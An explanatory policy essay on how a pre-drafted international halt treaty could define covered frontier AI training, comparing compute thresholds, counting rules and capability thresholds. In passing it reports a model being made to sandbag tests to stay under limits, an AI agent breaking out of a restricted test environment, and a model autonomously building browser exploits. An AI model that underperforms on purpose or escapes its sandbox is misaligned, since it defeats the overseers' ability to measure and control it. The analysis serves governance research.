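# Defining the frontier AI training that an international halt would stop, years before the halt

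## What a halt treaty has to define, and why the date matters

A halt treaty would be an agreement between states to stop training frontier AI models, both in government projects and in companies under their jurisdiction. Frontier models are those with capabilities at or near the limit of what current methods can produce. Hardly anyone wants to stop the training of many other AI systems, such as spam filters and software that reads X-rays, so the treaty would need to define its "covered training", meaning the training that the halt stops.

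States could negotiate all this when they want the halt, or they could settle the terms in advance and activate them later if AI development becomes alarming. A halt agreed in advance has a drafting date, when negotiators write the definition, and an activation date, possibly many years later, when the halt takes effect. The negotiators know the models, chips and training methods of their own day, but inspectors will have to apply the definition to whatever has replaced them by the activation date.

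The fullest public draft of a halt treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely, which might take decades. Its fifteen articles would limit the scale of training, with a ban on runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips, and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study before anyone makes them final.

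The halt in the MIRI draft would begin when the agreement enters into force, so the draft is not a dormant treaty. There would still be a gap between writing the limit and starting the halt, because Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. They want a text ready for when political will appears, and they expect models trained at their limit to be more capable by then than models trained at that limit today, "potentially much more".

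Early drafting seems worthwhile even though the text starts to age at once, because two rival governments would need time to agree on wording and inspections. The US government would not need such an agreement to slow its own companies, which it already regulates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could do this today with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

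A halt can also start too late for any definition of covered training to be enough, however well drafted. Scher and colleagues argue that once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments would have to control the use of that model as well as halt training. They expect controls on use to be more invasive.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters. Training means adjusting those parameters. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model predicts a huge body of data, mostly text, piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Any later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which repeats the adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement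 learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, when the model is in use.

A halt on training would still allow inference, so that people could keep using existing models. But the two overlap, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. The model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. AI Futures Project points out that a company could have an outside firm generate and grade those attempts and send back the results. Part of the training process would then appear in the firm's accounts as service to a customer.

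Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, at any stage. Methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as writing better prompts, don't count. They set a lower ceiling for post-training than for pretraining, and they count as post-training any training of a model that already exists when the agreement enters into force, even if the developer is continuing to pretrain it. The definition therefore depends on the activation date. The later the agreement takes effect, the more models, and more capable ones, developers can use as starting points under the lower ceiling.

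The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of elementary calculations, mainly multiplications and additions, that the chips perform. FLOP/s is the speed at which they perform them. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip the MIRI draft uses as its yardstick, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 32 years, or a thousand chips about 12 days. (Chips rarely sustain their rated speed in training; at half of it, both times double.) The total stays the same however the developer arranges the work, which makes it attractive to treaty drafters, but it does not directly measure what the resulting model can do.

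### Five tests for a definition

A good definition of covered training would pass five tests:

- Parties can apply it before a training run starts.
- Outsiders can check it.
- It tracks danger.
- It keeps its meaning between the drafting date and the activation date.
- It leaves ordinary computing alone.

It is not hard to find wording that passes any one of these. The difficulty is that the same wording tends to fail another.

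Scher and colleagues define superintelligence roughly as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger accurately, but nobody can apply a rule against training such AI before a run starts. The field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and it would be unwise to train a model to find out whether it has this one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a legal presumption that development exceeding the draft's limits without authorisation is an attempt at superintelligence, so in practice inspectors would enforce the limits rather than the definition.

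Scores on capability tests also track danger fairly closely, but outsiders may struggle to verify them. A developer that wants to stay under a limit could make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. That seems plausible for auditors with extensive access to an American company, but a treaty between the United States and China would first require negotiators to secure that kind of access.

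A limit on FLOP is easier to verify, because the developer has to budget the operations beforehand and a frontier run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. A model for medical diagnosis can take as many operations to train as a general-purpose model, so the draft needs an exception. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft's technical body may authorise specialised runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Scher and colleagues also concede that no one knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they set their limits low for that reason.

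The same FLOP limit becomes a worse measure of capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that trend holds and five years separate drafting from activation, a developer who stays just under the limit on the activation date could build a model that would have taken 243 times (3^5) as many operations on the drafting date. Inspectors could verify the number of operations as easily as before, but the limit would no longer correspond to the level of capability that the negotiators had in mind.

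Very broad wording stays applicable for longer, but it also covers ordinary computing. A ban on "any computation that adjusts the parameters of an AI" would still make sense in twenty years, but it would also cover training a spam filter. Scher and colleagues say their own definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. They chose a broad definition because, if a treaty prohibited only machine learning, researchers might develop another kind of AI that the wording doesn't cover and make rapid progress with it. Their draft relies on FLOP limits to exclude small-scale training from the ban, which brings back the problem of numerical limits becoming outdated.

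Lowering the limit every year would solve the problem for a while. But Scher and colleagues warn that if the threefold trend continued uninterrupted, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. To keep up with the danger, the limit would then have to cover computers in people's homes. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research into better algorithms as well as training.

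A halt might also avoid the need to define training. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could order frontier companies to use all of their computing power to serve outside customers and leave any surplus idle, which would rule out frontier training under any definition. The two main weaknesses the group sees are that companies might generate data beforehand for later use and that human engineers would go on making inference more efficient. A treaty that took this approach would still have to define which companies count as frontier companies and which customers count as outside ones, and both answers could change a good deal between drafting and activation.

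### The policy debate in late 2026

Preparing in advance for a slowdown became a mainstream idea in the AI industry in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking to prepare mechanisms, not to change the pace now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise described tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows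 for safety slowdown* (2026).

Not all signatories had a halt in mind. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". AI Futures Project reads "pacing" as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified level of capability. On that reading, a pacing scheme also needs a definition, because someone has to specify the level.

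Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled out a halt for now. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. The essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

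OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, comes nearer to a threshold that a treaty could use. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would have laboratories agree on the limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, and they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. They name no figure for the first limit and nobody to check compliance, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Constantin also reported that, by OpenAI's account, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. A single company can do that without a definition because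 it decides for itself which models to stop, but states that halt together need a definition they all share.

Governments have moved towards talks and voluntary commitments. At the end of September the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Days earlier Washington and Beijing had agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* added that the two presidents had settled on "super intelligence" as their name for the technology. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining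 it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would ask for independent checks on safety, reports of incidents and the ability of people to intervene.

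Press accounts of the accord, the two summits and the British plan mention no definition of the training that a halt would stop. The closest equivalent in existing law is probably in the European Union's AI Act, which uses the number of operations in a model's training to determine whether its developer has extra duties.

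## Compute thresholds: counting the operations in a training run

A compute threshold consists of a number and a counting rule, which determines which operations go into the total. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is as capable as the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A treaty with a threshold of T covers a piece of training if its total under the counting rule, C, is greater than T.

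Public debate is mostly about T, but negotiators would also have to agree on C. There is no standard method for them to copy, according to Pistillo and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Arms control has long used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because a number spares the parties arguments over the meaning of words. But a nuclear test has one yield, whereas the size of a training run depends on what the parties decide to count.

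A compute threshold limits the total number of operations in a training run, while a hardware limit is expressed as a speed in FLOP/s. The MIRI draft uses both. It requires monitoring of any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with unmonitored hardware could therefore reach the banned scale only very slowly.

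### Estimating the total

For language models, the standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The algorithm then works backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much work, or four operations.

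DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft and about a third of the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about one in eighteen are active for any given token. If a treaty carelessly defined N as total rather than active parameters, the same run would come to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would be well over the EU threshold instead of well under it.

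A developer knows N and D before training starts, so it can report the estimate in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend this method in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Inspectors who don't trust a developer's paperwork would probably prefer to count this way.

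The two methods can give different totals even when everyone is honest. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can raise the work per parameter and token from six operations to about eight. With this recomputation counted, training DeepSeek-V3 took up to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which becomes significant for very long texts.

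Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical, since the compute used in the largest pretraining runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. That seems right for a reporting requirement. Under a halt, however, the limit would stay fixed and developers would plan their runs to finish just below it, so a difference of a third in the count could decide whether a run was legal.

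### Choices in the counting rule

Chips can do arithmetic with fewer bits per number, which is less precise but faster. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A drafter could count all operations equally or weight them by precision, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one. But with weighting alone, a run of 3 × 10^24 4-bit operations would count as 7.5 × 10^23 and fall below the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues avoid this by using either the equivalent in FP16 (the common 16-bit format) or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. The draft does not give a conversion rate, although its formula for chip speed multiplies operations by the number of bits.

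Developers could also switch to another type of arithmetic between the drafting date and the activation date. The EU Act refers only to floating-point operations. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 referred to "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler prefer the general word "operations", so that a rule would still apply after such a switch.

Developers also experiment on a small scale, restart after hardware faults and sometimes abandon a run halfway. Pistillo and colleagues note that published estimates normally include only the final pretraining run. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the EU's guidelines similarly use "large pre-training run" to mean the one that builds a model's general capabilities, which may follow smaller experimental runs.

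It might be better to count every operation whose results survive in the final parameters than to exclude all failed runs, because a developer could declare a run a failure and then start the next one from its half-trained parameters. This rule would still ignore a run that contributed nothing to the finished model, which seems fair. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the work up to that copy would count, but the work lost in the crash would not.

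Hyperparameter searches raise a similar problem. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the model, often by training many versions and comparing the results. Scher and colleagues include large searches in their definition of a training run. Their wording suggests, but does not quite establish, that a whole search counts as one run. Two hundred trials of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each would need no approval or monitoring if counted separately, but as one run they would total 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and break the ban.

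Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other AI models have generated. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the EU Act counts the compute used to generate this text, but the Biden order did not. The amount can be substantial. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model largely on synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In what Epoch AI calls an extreme case, generating that text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. The MIRI draft apparently doesn't count this compute, since generating text changes no parameters.

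PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the EU rule as covering all compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including compute used to generate synthetic data. A treaty would also have to specify whether discarded text counts, since a developer may generate far more than it keeps. If the text comes from another company's model, as phi-4's did, inspectors need that company's records too. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on training compute, with separate parts on what to estimate and how to estimate it.

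Some of the compute behind a modern model is even harder to assign to a training run. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that developers train to grade the main model's attempts. Epoch AI notes that existing rules do not count the compute used to build it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used AI models to create practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, including tasks and grading criteria. It is not obvious how much of the compute used for this a treaty should count as training.

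Opinion has shifted most on whether to count post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance apply to pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute (and at most 14% in the large models they knew of), and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be impractical. A year later, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training, which mostly uses reinforcement learning, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. The argument that post-training is too small to matter therefore held for only about a year, and a treaty drafted in advance might have to wait longer than that before it is used.

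To see how much the rules matter together, consider an imaginary project with this budget:

- 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the final pretraining run
- 2 × 10^23 for an earlier run that failed
- 1 × 10^23 for a hyperparameter search
- 2 × 10^23 for synthetic data, the same proportion as for phi-4
- 0.8 × 10^23 for post-training

| Counting rule | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only, as Heim and Koessler recommend | 8.0 × 10^23 |
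| Pretraining and post-training, as in the Biden order | 8.8 × 10^23 |
| Pretraining, post-training and synthetic data, as in the EU Act | 1.08 × 10^24 |
| Everything in the budget | 1.38 × 10^24 |

Under a single limit of 10^24 on total operations, the project is legal only if synthetic data does not count. Still, the highest total is only 1.7 times the lowest, and disagreements about where to set the limit are far larger.

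### The numbers in laws and proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set compute thresholds. One is the MIRI draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

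There are fewer precedents for legal thresholds. President Trump revoked the Biden order when he returned to office in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in 2024, but a milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents |
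| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer must report to the government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban |
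| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | Licence |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is 1,000 times the lowest, partly because the drafters want to stop different things. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. By that estimate, Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would license models at the frontier and ban those well beyond it, while MIRI would ban training at a scale developers had already passed many times. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations as of mid-2025.

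MIRI explains its limit in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI says the dangerous scale of training is uncertain, and that the models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous capabilities. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also allowed for one or two years of better methods before the agreement took effect. MIRI concedes that the limit is still a gamble that 10^24 operations, with the methods and data available before the agreement, are too few to be dangerous.

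Heim and Koessler think that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that costly rules apply to few models. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre follow this pattern, setting their bans at 100 times the level that requires a licence. MIRI's ban, by contrast, begins at a tenth of the level at which the EU requires paperwork. The disagreement is mainly about how much harm a mistake could do. If a single run slightly above the danger point could lead to human extinction, a wide margin is worth having even if it prevents a lot of harmless training.

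A low limit is harder to enforce because more organisations have the means to exceed it. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 implies about $700 million for 10^27, which few organisations can spend. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 within weeks, while 100,000 of them, at half their rated 16-bit speed, would need nearly eight months for 10^27.

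Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more by their cooling equipment. The cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but gives this little weight.

Evidence from 2026 weighs against the high thresholds. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training, and in many cases considerably fewer. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have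 used more. Even so, a ban at 10^27 would have allowed Anthropic to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Those at or below 10^26 would also fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

### The argument for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues, and MIRI all defend compute thresholds, and their reasoning overlaps enough to set out as one argument:

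1. A rule on training needs a test that regulators can apply before a run begins, and nobody can reliably predict at that point what the model will be able to do.
2. With given methods and data, more training compute produces a model that makes smaller errors in prediction.
3. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable.
4. More capable models tend to be more dangerous.
5. With given methods, a developer can't cut compute substantially without getting a less capable model.
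6. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets.
7. No other available measure has all these advantages.

Conclusion: training compute is the best available proxy for danger.

The link between compute and prediction error has the firmest evidence. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and found that the error falls smoothly as compute rises, in patterns known as scaling laws. Companies use these laws to forecast from small experiments how a large model will perform. MIRI cautions that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and neither is fixed at the moment.

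The link between error and capability is looser. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic until around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The worry for a treaty is that its threshold could be just above one of these jumps without anyone knowing.

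Heim and Koessler point out that a model's danger depends not only on its capability but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it tracks prediction error imperfectly, and each later link in the chain from compute to danger is also imperfect.

Their practical case is strong. A company cannot quietly halve its compute and keep the same model, whereas it can raise or lower its score on a particular benchmark without much changing what the model can do. Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer is using, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Compute also rises with cost, so a well-placed threshold exempts students and small firms. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates would track danger better, but these are harder to carry out and come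 too late to serve as a first test. The number of users, another candidate, is unknown until after release.

This argument supports something weaker than a ban, though. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and they say it should generally not be the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues also treat it as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on evaluations, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being trained at all. A ban would also leave a dangerous model just below the threshold without further checks unless the treaty adds them, as the MIRI draft does by monitoring smaller runs.

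MIRI answers that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain by the time anyone examines it. Whether compute is a good enough measure for a ban therefore depends a lot on whether one accepts that claim. MIRI can also point to its draft's restrictions on research, which supporters of filters do not propose. If those restrictions worked, compute would track capability better during the halt than it does now, but they would have no effect in the years between drafting and activation.

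### Objections

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker questioned whether compute is a usable proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agreed that the proxy is crude but replied that Hooker misunderstood its purpose, since existing laws mostly use it to decide which models deserve attention. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

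The reply about purpose is a good defence of the EU Act, but it doesn't help a treaty that bans training above the line. The prediction of gradual change has not been very accurate. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. That extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. o1, which also spends longer on each answer, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

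An operation in one stage of training can add far more to a model's capability than an operation in another, but a simple total counts them equally. According to Epoch AI, researchers do not yet understand how each stage contributes to capability, or how the stages interact, well enough to weight them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that adjusting the threshold from time to time would be enough, though it might be if only pretraining were becoming more efficient. Developers can also make a model more useful after training by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment, and a count of training operations does not measure that improvement.

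Epoch AI recommends combining compute with other evaluations rather than abandoning it. Developers still decide in advance roughly how much compute to use, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it allows comparisons between organisations. Epoch AI also suggests that governments might regulate organisations instead of individual models.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House on AI, takes that last idea further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research, because a model's training compute is an unreliable guide to its risks. This would work reasonably well in a country with a handful of known frontier developers. It would work less well in a halt treaty, because a government could move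 the work to a ministry or a new laboratory. The parties would also still have to specify what a covered organisation may train.

### Exemptions and special thresholds

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may grant exceptions for medicine, safety work, self-driving vehicles and any other activity that its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a supervised run above 10^24 operations, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China could each veto any exception, so either could obstruct the other's medical or car industry.

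It may be difficult to tell whether a model is narrow. A developer could apply for a medical exemption and then train on so much general text that the result was a general-purpose model with medical knowledge. The MIRI draft gives inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing this. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer must hand over a description of the run that includes all training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.

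Some narrow models may need a lower threshold. The Biden order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers took MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs, and set it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents.

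Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute. They think the case for a threshold may be stronger for language models trained on biological sequences, though the evidence there is also thin.

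The word "primarily" also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations on data that is 40% biological sequences. The order would not have applied, because the data is not primarily biological and the run is below the general threshold of 10^26. Yet the biological part of the training alone took about 40 times the limit for biological models. The MIRI draft has no separate limit for biology and hardly needs one for this purpose, since any run above 10^22 operations requires approval whatever the data.

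## Capability thresholds: defining training by what the model can do

A capability threshold would cover the training of any model that can perform a listed task, or that scores above a set level on a test, however much compute the training takes. Even people who propose compute thresholds would often prefer this. Scher and colleagues, for example, say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the trained system. As methods improve, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models, whereas "a model that can design a pandemic virus" would mean much the same in 2036 as in 2026. A capability threshold would also allow a huge but harmless model and cover a small dangerous one.

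Nobody can apply a capability threshold before a training run starts, because a model's abilities become known only after training. MIRI adds that a developer could cross such a threshold by accident, which is harder to do with a limit on the number of operations used in training.

A model's capabilities may be discovered only after its release, as an experiment from late 2026 shows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's researchers discovered this when the model was already public and could not be recalled. Suppose a treaty had covered the training of any model that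 can turn a published security fix into a working attack on a major browser without human help. To apply that definition in advance, negotiators could have tried using tests during training, forecasts, or what the developer intended or should have expected.

### Applying the definition before training ends

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a training run. Inspectors could give each checkpoint a set of security fixes and an isolated computer running Firefox, and stop the run if any checkpoint produced a working attack. The MIRI draft has a similar provision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its technical body may ask for checkpoints, and it may order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The order can apply to a class of runs, which makes sense because one developer's result is evidence about others who use similar methods.

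At Epoch AI's price, testing 20 checkpoints against six versions of Firefox would cost about $120,000. That is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier run, but about an eighth of MIRI's cost estimate for a run of 10^24 operations.

A failed test is harder to interpret. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had no training in following instructions or using tools, so inspectors would have to add some post-training to each copy to avoid missing abilities that the developer could bring out later. Even a finished model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Epoch AI could not get GLM 5.3 to repeat its success on the Chrome browser, but Bogaart and colleagues say that better prompting or a stronger model could change that.

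If a checkpoint passes the test, a model with the banned ability already exists. This is tolerable for browser attacks, since inspectors could lock up or delete the copy, but testing for an ability such as escaping human control might itself cause a disaster. The threshold would therefore have to be set below the ability negotiators fear, and deciding how far below requires a forecast.

To make a forecast, a developer could train several small models with the planned data and methods, measure them, and extrapolate to the full size. This may fail in the browser example, because if every small model scores zero out of six, the extrapolation will also be zero until models are large enough to have the ability. Evaluators can partly address this by giving credit for intermediate steps, such as finding the flaw or crashing the browser. The best-established forecasts are of pretraining loss, which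 is only loosely linked to ability. MIRI calls it notoriously difficult to find a benchmark that matches real use.

A treaty would also have to say how likely the ability must be before the training is covered. Under a "more likely than not" rule, a developer would be allowed to take a 40% chance of building the banned model. A 1% rule would probably stop most large runs, because forecasters can rarely be so confident that an ability will not appear. A low figure seems right for abilities that could kill millions of people. But the developer's own staff would probably make the forecast, since they know the methods best, and an inspector would find their assumptions hard to refute.

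A treaty could instead ban training meant to produce the ability. Scher and colleagues quote a similar arms control rule, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They note that this wording does not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident, and they want their agreement to prevent accidental superintelligence too. Skill at attacking software tends to come with skill at writing it, so GLM 5.3's developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted a good general programming model.

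"Reasonably expected to produce" is stricter, and it should stay useful longer than a numerical threshold because it tightens as evidence accumulates, without anyone having to amend the text. Before Epoch AI's experiment, a developer might have argued that no freely available model had done such a thing. Now anyone who trains a stronger programming model ought to expect it.

A threshold based on expected capabilities needs a judge. National courts often decide what a company should have foreseen, and they can demand its internal documents, but the United States and China are unlikely to give a foreign or international court that power over their leading AI projects. A developer could also evade the threshold by making no forecasts and then saying that it expected nothing, so the treaty would have to require developers to make forecasts and keep records of them.

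### What an inspector could do with the MIRI definition

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but the definition includes no score or test. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre during a properly documented run of 5 × 10^23 operations. The inspector could test the model on parts of the definition, such as hacking or designing pathogens, but the definition doesn't say which parts matter or how many would be enough. The inspector might therefore believe that the model was a superintelligence but be unable to establish it. Whether a plan to destroy humanity would succeed also depends on the world's defences, so the same model might meet the definition in one year and not in another.

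Other clauses set the practical restrictions. Under Article I, states must not develop superintelligence, "seek to develop" it, or allow activities that "materially advance" towards it, but the only such activities covered are those the agreement describes. The legal presumption about a developer's aim does not help against a training run below the draft's limits, so a suspicious government would have to rely on the wording of Article I alone.

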